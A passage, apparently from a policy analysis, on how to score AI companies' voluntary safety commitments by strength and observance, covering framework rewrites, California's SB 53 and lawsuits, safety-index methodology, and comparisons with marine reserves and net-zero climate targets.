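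This argument has some merit. If Anthropic no longer expected to keep the promise, leaving it in place would have misled people who relied on it, and changing it in public was more honest than breaking it later. But a pause commitment is useful precisely when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise, so their existence can't be the whole reason for withdrawing it.

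Other companies moved in the same direction. Reviewers for the Institute found that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

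Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. It also cautioned that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, is on that panel. The caution applies more to the verdict on the whole industry than to the finding that four companies changed their pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

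According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development. The pause would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together on the same verifiable terms, and no company has committed to pause first. The proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

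For now, a promise of this kind should count as having almost no strength. Similarly, treaties often enter into force only after enough states have ratified them, and such treaties are not counted as in force before then.

### Scoring a rewrite

When a company weakens a promise, its strength score should fall but its observance score should not change. A company can't break a promise that no longer exists, and the Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Counting every revision as a breach would also discourage companies from correcting mistakes.

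A company can't avoid the penalty for breaking a promise by deleting it first if the analyst uses the same importance points to score strength and observance. Suppose the invented company withdraws its halting promise, worth 4 of its 17 points, and keeps its other promises. Its observance is 100%, but its strength falls to 76% of what it was. If it had left the promise in place and broken it, its strength would have stayed the same and its observance would have fallen to 76%, so the product of the two scores is the same either way.

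SaferAI's strength scores give halting so little weight that deleting a promise to pause would hardly change the result. Analysts who use its percentages should therefore report halting in a separate column.

The column is also useful for pause commitments, which are conditional and coded "not applicable" until the condition arises. If a company withdraws such a commitment before then, it never enters the observance record. A count of commitments withdrawn before they came due would show readers how often this happens.

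When a company withdraws a promise from its own framework, the change may also conflict with a pledge it has not withdrawn. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the Seoul pause commitment, and a framework that makes stopping depend on competitors arguably falls short of it. The companies could reply that they set their own thresholds and may revise them. This is a dispute about wording, so the Seoul promise gets a range like the one for GPT-5.3-Codex. The analyst should publish that range as a note beside the score, because a deduction would count the rewrite twice.

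### Which version was in force

The analyst has to judge conduct against the text in force at the time, which takes some record-keeping. METR's *Published company policies* lists the versions of Anthropic's policy with the month each was published.

| Version | Published | Months until the next version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | 13 |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | 5 |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | 2 |
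| 2.2 | May 2025 | 9 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | 2 |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | less than 1 |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | 1 |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | not listed |

Version 3.4 is now current. Two versions appeared in April 2026, so the month isn't enough to identify which one applied to a model released around then. The analyst needs exact dates and a saved copy of each version.

The publication date of a change is a better starting point than the date the company adopted it, because outsiders can only hold a company to a text they can read. Under SB 53, a large developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so its public text and actual policy may differ in the meantime. Until the developer publishes the change, the analyst should use the existing public text.

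A clarification should likewise apply only to later releases. OpenAI explained its reading of the cyber safeguards in the system card released with the disputed model, so that explanation can settle what the company promises for its next model but not what it had already promised for this one.

Strength and observance scores must also refer to the same version. An analyst shouldn't multiply SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic, which applies to version 2.2, by an observance score based on the company's conduct in autumn 2026. For a figure covering a whole year, the analyst can average the strength of the versions in force, weighting each by the number of days it applied. A company with a strength of 0.40 for two months and 0.30 for the other ten averages about 0.32. A figure for a single date should use only the version then in force.

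### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

Since January 2026, a large developer in California can violate the law by not following its own framework. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, the law's framework duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework, and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights.

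The company decides what to promise on each subject, and the law then makes that promise enforceable. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the National Law Review notes that private parties have no right to sue for noncompliance.

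The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute therefore had legal consequences that a similar dispute in 2025 would not have had. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI violated state law. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied.

The law does little to make the promises stronger. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described its requirement as "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". A company may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

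The law may encourage vagueness, because a company that says it "may" take a step can't violate the law by skipping it. Observance scores could then rise while strength scores fall, and an analyst who published only observance scores would report an improvement.

SB 53 also complicates the distinction between voluntary and legally required practice, because it requires large developers to have a framework and follow it but leaves the content voluntary. The clearest approach is to keep these frameworks in the voluntary count and mark them as legally enforceable from January 2026. Smaller signatories stay unmarked because SB 53 does not penalise them for breaking their own frameworks.

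### Enforcement so far

The legal actions over the companies' conduct in 2026 have relied mainly on older and broader laws.

| Date | Who acted | Step | Laws involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2026 | Fifteen state attorneys general | Letter to OpenAI | Consumer protection and data privacy laws |
| 12 November 2026 | Four nonprofits | Suit against five AI companies | California's Unfair Competition Law |
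| 16 November 2026 | California's attorney general | Suit against OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |

In the August letter, officials led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it controlled the tests. They warned that OpenAI "may have violated" the law but did not find that it had. California didn't sign the letter.

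Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is a suit by nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. It seeks a court order rather than damages. Only the attorney general can recover SB 53's penalties, so private groups need another law to sue the companies.

California filed its own suit four days later. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit rests on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to International Business Times UK's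 *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, an injunction and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The $2,500 is far below SB 53's maximum, which suggests that the state isn't mainly trying to collect penalties for a broken framework.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. The attorney general's office says the full scope is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). For scoring, all of this stays under "no evidence", except for facts that OpenAI has conceded.

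According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report on critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027. The law firm says the information will be anonymised and combined, so it may not help much with scores for individual companies. An analyst could use it to check whether companies' public disclosures account for most of the incidents they report to the state.

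### Whether an unkept commitment is coverage

Suppose a company signs a pledge, publishes a strong framework and then breaks every promise in it. Does the pledge still cover the company?

One view is that a company that ignores its safety framework should not count as covered. On this view, the purpose of measuring coverage is to learn how many companies safety rules constrain, so a company that does as it pleases has zero coverage. Counting it would repeat the mistake of counting signatures, because adopting a framework, like signing a pledge, doesn't show that a company follows it.

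The other side points to ordinary law, where a speed limit still applies to drivers who exceed it. Only someone covered by a rule can break it. If a commitment stopped applying once it was broken, a company could escape it by violating it, and critics could no longer say the company had done anything wrong. Whether a rule applies to someone and whether that person obeys it are separate facts, which is also why an analyst scores strength and observance separately.

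People on this side can also argue that a broken promise still has effects. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a specific failure only because OpenAI had published its framework. OpenAI defended itself by disputing what the text meant, not by claiming it was free to ignore it, so both sides accepted the framework as the standard. California has gone further and argues in court that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

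The speed limit is a poor comparison for most voluntary commitments, though, because many drivers slow down to avoid a fine. Without fines, the limit would still apply on paper, but a traffic planner could learn little from the sign about how fast people drive. A commitment with no penalty is similarly weak evidence of what a company does, although criticism may have some of the effect of a fine. xAI did eventually publish its model card, but nobody outside the company can tell whether criticism was the reason.

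Voluntary commitments carry no legal penalty, and they also differ from laws because a company can rewrite its own. Some laws carry no penalty either, including many that place duties on governments, but they still bind because the people under them can't change them alone and a court can declare a breach. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework lawfully and in public. After such a change, critics can still quote the old text, but they can't say that the company is violating it.

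SB 53 closes part of this gap because a court can now decide whether a large developer broke its framework and fine it if so. The company can still change its commitments for the future, so the framework is more like a contract that one party may amend with notice than a rule fixed by law.

The California suit also supports the second side less than it appears to. A law against deceptive business practices can apply to misleading statements in a framework, a blog post or an advertisement. CBS News reports that the state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. A company could make that assurance without joining any voluntary regime, so the suit mainly shows that public statements can have legal consequences, and it will show less than that if the court rejects the claims.

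The first side has the better argument about adjusted coverage. This number is meant to show legislators how far voluntary rules limit what companies do, and a broken promise did not limit the company on that occasion. The promise should therefore earn no credit for the period of the breach. The second side is right about nominal coverage, which should still count the company as a signatory.

A company that breaks one promise and keeps nine stays in the adjusted count and earns credit for the nine, weighted by importance. If the nine were easy to keep and the broken one would have delayed a product, the weights will reflect most of that difference.

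Someone who finds a score of zero too harsh for a broken promise could give it a small credit, perhaps 0.1, where an outside body can penalise the breach, since the risk of a penalty may affect what the company does next time. That would be reasonable once California has penalised a company for breaking its framework. Until then, the credit would reward companies for being subject to untested enforcement.

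It is better to score a company that broke its promise at zero, the same as a company that never made one, and to publish the number of signatories with a confirmed breach beside the total. There is an argument for a negative score, because a broken promise may do more harm than no promise if customers and governments relied on it and put off other protections. But negative scores would turn coverage into a measure of harm, and a few companies that broke their promises could cancel out others whose promises do restrain them.

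## Using safety indices and lab scorecards as inputs

The AI Safety Index's grades are poor substitutes for either the strength score or the observance score, though the evidence behind them is very useful. Coding every promise a company has made, against every version of its framework, takes a lot of work, and several organisations already publish scores for AI companies that could be used instead. The Index is the most obvious candidate because it covers both documents and conduct.

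### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition came out in July, and the institute still listed it as current on 2 December 2026. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release, grouped into six domains.

The Institute picks companies with highly capable models, including at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. This leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Only seven of the 20 Seoul signatories have a grade, so the Index can't supply scores for a whole regime.

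Staff at the Institute gathered evidence from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They arranged the evidence by company and indicator and sent it to seven outside experts, who gave the companies letter grades in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so each expert could decide which mattered most.

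The Institute then averaged the experts' grades in each domain and averaged the six domains. If $E_d$ is the set of experts who graded domain $d$, and $g_{ied}$ is the grade that expert $e$ gave company $i$ there, the overall score is

$$G_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\frac{1}{|E_d|}\sum_{e \in E_d} g_{ied}.$$

The six domains count equally, though one has ten indicators and three have only four. Outsiders can't work out how much any single indicator contributed. The Institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how often the experts disagreed. The White House study does let readers see this for its two scorers.

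The table shows the overall scores next to those from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). It also shows the July 2026 grades in three domains.

| Company | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
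| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Some of the change in scores between editions may come from changes in method. The July edition added two indicators to Current Harms, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel.

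### Which grades bear on strength and which on conduct

Only part of the overall score has anything to do with a company's commitments.

| Domain | Indicators | What the experts look at | Use in an adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk | Strength |
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests that the company or outsiders actually ran | Conduct |
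| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | Conduct, much of it outside any pledge |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy and research for much more capable systems, internal monitoring | Mostly neither |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing | Neither |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, incident reporting, lobbying, signing of pledges | Mixed |

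The Safety Frameworks grade can't be used directly as a strength score, because a company can get above an F without publishing a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two of the nine companies, have no published framework, and both got a D-minus. Alibaba's grade rose from an F in December, although it still had nothing published in July.

The Future of Life Institute explains that companies without a framework got some credit for signing relevant safety commitments, and that Z.ai and Alibaba got a little more for having dedicated safety teams. Signing probably counted for less than having a safety team, since Mistral signed at Seoul and got an F, while Alibaba did not sign and got a D-minus. Safety teams belong in the separate column for good practice, so Z.ai and Alibaba should both get zero for strength.

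Anthropic's framework grade rose from C-plus to B-minus in the same edition in which the panel criticised the company for weakening its pause pledge. The panel also credited the new policy with outside reviews and a detailed account of its thresholds, which may well justify a better grade overall. But an analyst of the Seoul regime who relied on that grade would record an improvement in the framework and miss the weakening of its most demanding promise.

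The Risk Assessment domain deliberately excludes stated commitments, so it measures how much testing a company does, regardless of how much it promised. Suppose one company promises ten kinds of test and runs six, while another promises two and runs both. Observance is 60% for the first and 100% for the second, but a panel judging the quality of testing would probably prefer the first. Although the grade is informative about safety, it can rank the two companies in the wrong order on whether they kept their promises.

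The Current Harms score is an even less direct measure of whether companies keep their commitments. Much of it reflects benchmark performance, which reviewers described as clearing "basic functionality", and it also covers military contracts, which the Seoul commitments don't mention. Reports that xAI's Grok chatbot generated sexual images of minors contributed heavily to the company's F. This is a serious failing, but whether it broke a voluntary promise depends on what xAI had signed.

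The findings behind the grades are more useful than the grades. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". An analyst can compare that with OpenAI's promises about when testing happens. The panel also found that none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm, for the flagship models it examined. That would be a breach only for a company that had promised such trials. The grading sheets give evidence like this for each company and indicator, and using them is much quicker than gathering the evidence from scratch.

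The Institute doesn't try to assess how well companies protect their model weights, though, because companies so rarely disclose it. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover the July attack on Hugging Face, the September accord or the outside evaluators who started work in the autumn.

### Turning a grade into a fraction

The formula for adjusted coverage uses numbers between 0 and 1, and the obvious way to convert a grade is to divide it by the top of the scale. The Future of Life Institute's scale goes up to 4.3 (an A-plus) in the full report, but only to 4.0 (an A) on the web page for the same edition. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is 61.9% of 4.3 and 66.5% of 4.0.

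The choice of divisor doesn't affect the order of the companies or the ratios between them, so a note naming the divisor is enough. The bigger problem is that the panel graded companies against a standard of adequate safety, and a C on that standard doesn't mean that a company made half of the possible commitments or kept half of the ones it made. Dividing also treats the gap between a B and a C as equal to the gap between a D and an F.

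For the five companies that have both a framework grade from the Index and a SaferAI score, dividing the grade by 4.0 gives a percentage 1.6 to 2.5 times as high as SaferAI's score for the same document. Google DeepMind, for example, gets 50% from its C in the Index and 20% from SaferAI.

The overall grades have the same problem. The seven Seoul signatories in the Index average 36% if their overall scores are divided by 4.0, or 34% if divided by 4.3. On SaferAI's scores, with zero for Mistral and Z.ai, the same seven average 18%. An analyst who switched sources between reports would appear to find that the industry's commitments had roughly doubled or halved.

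The letters also lose information. The Institute seems to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 appears as a C-plus although it is closer to the 2.7 of a B-minus. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from a C-plus to a C, although the report's text still calls it a C-plus. Mistral's five Fs and one D-minus would average 0.12 if each letter had its nominal value, but its published score is 0.33. Some of those Fs must therefore represent scores above zero, and an F can cover any score up to 0.7.

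Alibaba's D-minus is worth 0.7 points on the 4.0 scale, or 17.5%. SaferAI scores Amazon's existing framework at 18% and xAI's at 16%.

It is better not to convert scores. If an analyst has to, because no other rater covers a company, the converted score should have its own label and shouldn't be added to SaferAI's percentages.

### Counting one source twice

Averaging several raters' scores cancels out their individual mistakes only if they make those mistakes independently, but raters of AI companies borrow a good deal from one another.

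SaferAI supplied the Index's framework indicators and shared the evidence behind its own ratings. The Institute's panel did all the scoring, so the framework grades are a second opinion, but the panel relied largely on questions and passages that SaferAI had chosen. If SaferAI overlooked a paragraph of Meta's framework, the panel could easily have overlooked it too.

The cost of this overlap is easy to calculate. Suppose two scores each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and their errors have a correlation of $r$. The error variance of their average is

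$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+r)}{2}.$$

Averaging the two scores halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but removes only a tenth of it if the errors have correlation $r = 0.8$. Nobody has measured $r$ for SaferAI and the Index, but it is unlikely to be near zero. It is therefore safer to take the strength score from SaferAI alone and use the Index's framework grade as a check, rereading the framework wherever the two differ a lot.

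The Index also overlaps with AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, because its Existential Safety domain uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. It overlaps with the count of signatories too, because two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing are signing the Seoul commitments and signing the EU Code. Adjusted coverage already leaves non-signatories out of the numerator, so multiplying a signatory's weight by its overall Index score would credit it twice for signing.

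### AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index

AI Lab Watch (Stein-Perlman, 2025), the work of one person, listed actions that companies could take to make AI safer, grouped them into seven weighted categories and scored seven companies on what they had publicly done. In July 2025 the scores ran from 27% for Anthropic to 1% for DeepSeek. The categories go well beyond frameworks and include planning for dangerous capabilities and sharing information about risks.

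Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great" about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025. The site is still a good record of what companies had done by then, but it predates all the 2026 framework changes and shouldn't go into a current figure.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 only on how much they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the third edition, from 2025, the average score fell from 58 to 40, though new indicators may account for part of the drop. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

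IBM's result is a good reason to treat transparency separately from the strength of commitments. IBM ranks highest in the Transparency Index, but it is also one of the Seoul signatories that METR leaves out of its count of safety frameworks. A developer can disclose a lot about its current model and promise nothing about the next one. The Index is relevant to an adjusted count only for promises to publish information, such as the public reporting in both the White House and Seoul texts, and even there the analyst would want the individual indicators rather than the overall score.

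### Why raters disagree

SaferAI scores Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. The Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead, at 2.01 to 1.32, and AI Lab Watch had it ahead by 20% to 5%. An adjusted count depends on the ratio of Google DeepMind's score to Meta's, which ranges from about 1 to 4 across the three raters.

A rank correlation summarises how far two raters agree on order. For $n$ companies, with $d_i$ the difference between company $i$'s two ranks, Spearman's version is

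$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 1 for identical orders and -1 for opposite ones. SaferAI and the Index have only five companies in common.

| Company | SaferAI, Dec 2025 | AI Safety Index, Dec 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| **Rank correlation with SaferAI** | | **0.7** | **0.9** |

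SaferAI's ranking differs from the July 2026 grades only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. The correlation is 0.7 with the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 scores, which are closer in date to SaferAI's study. The difference between the two correlations comes entirely from Meta and xAI, which were only 0.07 points apart in December and had swapped places by July.

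Five companies are too few to prove much. Of the 120 ways to order them, 14 have a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher with SaferAI's order, so two unrelated rankings would agree that closely by chance about one time in nine. Five of the 120 reach 0.9. Both raters also put Anthropic and OpenAI on top, which few people dispute, so the comparison mainly tests how they order the other three. And since SaferAI supplied the Index's framework indicators, some agreement is built in. According to the Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so a current figure would require repeating the calculation with those.

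Investors have had the same trouble for longer with ratings of companies' environmental and social records. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six rating agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings. They sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts: scope (which topics to include), measurement (how a company performs on a given topic) and weight (how much each topic matters). Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

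Stelling and colleagues attribute the raters' disagreement about Meta and Google DeepMind to scope, since the other raters also consider safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind does better. This surely explains part of the difference in overall scores. It can't explain all of it, because the Index also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta on frameworks alone, with a C-plus to Meta's D-plus in December 2025 and a C to Meta's C-minus in July 2026. Those framework grades covered the same topics as SaferAI's ratings, so the remaining disagreement is mostly a difference in measurement, in that the panel read much the same evidence and judged Google DeepMind more favorably.

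The panel's marks may also reflect a general impression of each company. Berg and colleagues found that an agency's overall view of a company tends to influence its marks in particular categories. An expert who respects Google DeepMind's research might read "may be updated if deemed necessary" more charitably than SaferAI did. Outsiders cannot check this without the Index's confidential grades.

Changing the weights could reverse SaferAI's ranking of Meta and Google DeepMind, but not the Index's. Meta leads in three of SaferAI's four dimensions and trails in risk treatment, where it scores 20% and Google DeepMind scores 27%. Raising the weight of risk treatment from 25% to 35%, and cutting the other three equally, would put Google DeepMind ahead. In the Index, Google DeepMind has the better grade in all six domains, so no set of domain weights could put Meta ahead. SaferAI's one-point gap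 is therefore weak evidence that Meta's framework is stronger, and an analyst would do best to treat the two companies' frameworks as roughly equal in strength.

Two very different scores for a company's model-weight security could both be right, because they can measure different things. The White House study gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft 67% for protecting their weights, based on three yes-or-no questions about ordinary good practice. Stein-Perlman gave no company more than 5%. He asked whether companies were preparing to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable hacking institutions, by the time AI greatly speeds up research.

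The choice of criteria can shift a whole set of scores in the same way. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 practices from a British government list, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, and found that none met more than 82% of them. It presented this as a poor result, although 82% is more than twice SaferAI's top score of 34%.

When raters disagree because they differ in scope, averaging their scores makes little sense, and the analyst should use the rater whose topics match the claim. Differences in weights are easy to settle where the rater publishes its marks, as SaferAI does. Differences in measurement are harder, and if rereading the text doesn't settle them, the analyst should report a range for the coverage figure.

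### Writing to the test

Once a score affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to raise the score itself. SaferAI's published suggestions for improvement are well meant, but they make this easy. A company could quickly adopt dozens of them, since most of the 65 criteria require only text. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

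Half of the Index's ten Information Sharing indicators concern joining or cooperating with something: the Seoul commitments, the EU Code, a G7 reporting scheme, a public statement on superintelligence, and the Institute's own survey. If experts weighted all ten equally, which they don't have to, these five would make up a twelfth of a company's overall score. A company can improve on several of them without changing how it builds or tests a model.

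There is little sign yet that companies are changing their commitments to earn better ratings. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues report that the final version of August 2025 dropped them, the month after xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's limits. METR's comparison still credits xAI with thresholds. A company that cared a lot about its rating would probably have kept the stricter text.

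A promise that a company adds to please a rater can still be useful. In California, a large developer that publishes such a promise in its framework has to follow it. If the company doesn't act on the promise, the observance score should reflect that, provided the evidence comes from somewhere other than the company's own account.

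## How climate, ocean and health statistics discount promises

Researchers in ocean conservation, climate policy, public health and chemical regulation had to separate promises from results before AI companies signed any safety commitments. In each field they replaced a headline total with a stricter measure, and their methods show which parts of an adjusted count of AI commitments have a precedent.

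### Marine reserves

The share of the ocean officially designated as protected or conserved reached 10.01% in April 2026, up from 8.6% in 2024, according to IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026). Governments had meant to reach 10% by 2020. A square kilometre where nobody may fish counts the same as one open to many kinds of fishing. In Grist's *Marine protected areas aren't as protected as you think*, Angelo Villagomez of the Center for American Progress says countries rallied behind a target based on area because "it is easy to measure and communicate". Governments also like signatory counts because they are easy to measure and communicate.

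*The MPA Guide* (Grorud-Colvert, Sullivan-Stack and colleagues, 2021) proposed classifying each marine protected area (MPA) by how much activity it allows and how far the authorities have got in setting it up.

| Axis | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Fully protected | No extractive or destructive activity |
| Level | Highly protected | Light extraction with little total impact, such as a few people fishing with hand lines |
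| Level | Lightly protected | Moderate to substantial extraction |
| Level | Minimally protected | Extensive extraction, but no industrial fishing |
| Stage | Proposed or committed | Someone has publicly announced the reserve and its site |
| Stage | Designated | The reserve has legal recognition, boundaries and goals |
| Stage | Implemented | The rules are in force on the water and users know them |
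| Stage | Actively managed | Managers monitor the results and adjust the rules |

Assessors choose the level by looking at seven kinds of activity, including fishing, mining, anchoring and fish farming. Each level sets a maximum impact for every activity, so a strict ban on mining can't make up for heavy fishing. SaferAI's average allows such offsetting.

A marine reserve begins to protect the ocean only when it is implemented, and one that stays designated for years without implementation is called a "paper park". When Grorud-Colvert and colleagues wrote, countries reported 7.7% of the ocean as designated, but only 5.9% was in implemented reserves.

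MPAtlas' *Global MPA map* applies both axes by counting only areas that are implemented and fully or highly protected, which shrinks the total much further. Mongabay's *10% of the ocean is protected* (2026) puts these areas at about 3.3% of the ocean in March 2026, a third of the official figure. The official figure also includes areas managed mainly for other purposes that may still help wildlife, but these make up only about 0.22% of the ocean, so they explain little of the gap.

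A few decisions can change the stricter figure, 3.3%, substantially. The 100 largest reserves hold 89% of all MPA area, and 36% of their area is strongly protected and implemented, so they account for nearly all of it. Lance Morgan, whose institute runs MPAtlas, told Mongabay that US decisions to allow commercial fishing in four Pacific monuments might cut the figure by 0.5 to 0.7 points if they survive legal challenges. A count of AI companies weighted by compute would be just as sensitive to one large developer rewriting its framework.

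Even when strong rules are in force, people may not obey them. In a study that Grist reported in September 2026, Ella Clausius of the University of Tasmania and her colleagues compared fish on protected and unprotected shallow reefs to estimate the effects of several hundred reserves. They related those effects to each reserve's level of protection, compliance, size and age, and used the results to predict the effects of unsurveyed reserves. They estimated that only about a fifth of the total area of marine protected areas, or roughly 2% of the ocean, was "ecologically effective", which they defined as contributing to a doubling of fish biomass. Poor compliance with fishing restrictions was a major cause. The estimate for unsurveyed reserves depends on a model built from shallow reefs, so it is much less certain than the 3.3%.

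Governments and organisations have made 2,900 voluntary pledges at the Our Ocean conference since 2014. World Resources Institute's *Our Ocean Conference Commitment Implementation* (2026) reports that by May 2026 they had completed 41%, were working on another 41% and had not started 18%. These figures rely on progress updates from the countries and organisations themselves, and they give a modest pledge the same weight as a demanding one.

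The two axes fit AI commitments well. The level of protection corresponds to strength, and the stage corresponds to the early part of observance. The stage shows only whether the rules are operating, so an analyst would still need evidence that the company follows them. The comparison fails on outcomes, because biologists can count fish inside and outside a reserve, but there is no agreed measure of how much catastrophic risk a safety framework has removed.

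### Net-zero climate targets

Climate targets raise a harder problem because most are due decades from now. Around 2022, analysts who counted only the policies already in place projected warming of 2.5 to 3°C by 2100, while those who took every pledge at face value projected 1.5 to 2°C. Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues (2023), in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, rated how believable each pledge was and used the ratings to produce projections between these two.

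The confidence rating for each country's net-zero emissions target depended on three questions: whether the target was legally binding, whether the country had a credible plan to implement it, and whether current policies would already put emissions on a downward path over the next decade. Targets that did well on all three, such as the European Union's, earned "higher" confidence. A weaker answer to any question reduced the rating to "lower" or "much lower", and about 90% of the targets fell into those two groups.

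Legal force alone did not make net-zero targets credible. CarbonCopy's *World at high risk due to the credibility gap* reported that 12 of the 35 net-zero policies were legally binding. Australia had put its target into law, but Insurance Journal's *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023) listed the country among the laggards. Similarly, California's SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable, but that is not evidence that the company has a workable plan to follow it.

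Rogelj and colleagues then recomputed warming five times, adding the less credible promises step by step.

| Scenario | Promises that count | Median projected warming |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, only current policies | 2.6°C |
| B | Higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C |
| C | Higher- and lower-confidence net-zero targets | 2.0°C |
| D | All net-zero targets | 1.9°C |
| E | All net-zero targets and all pledges for 2030 | 1.7°C |

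The biggest step, 0.4°C, comes from adding the lower-confidence targets in scenario C. That group includes China and the United States, the two largest emitters, so the projection depends heavily on whether they keep their promises. A single discounted average would have hidden this. Rogelj and colleagues included or excluded whole groups of pledges and left readers to decide which scenario to believe, rather than assigning each pledge a probability that would have been hard to defend.

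The medians are also less precise than they look. Scenario A ranges from 1.7 to 3.0°C, depending on how governments continue their policies after 2030, and other climate-economic models gave results 0.3 to 0.4°C higher. Even so, the conclusion that the world remained on a high-risk path held across the variations tested.

They also defended targets that countries hadn't yet acted on. They argued that a target naturally comes before its implementation, since setting one that a country is certain to meet adds no ambition. The same argument applies to a company that makes a difficult promise early. It supports scoring the promise on current evidence and rescoring it later, but not awarding full credit in the meantime.

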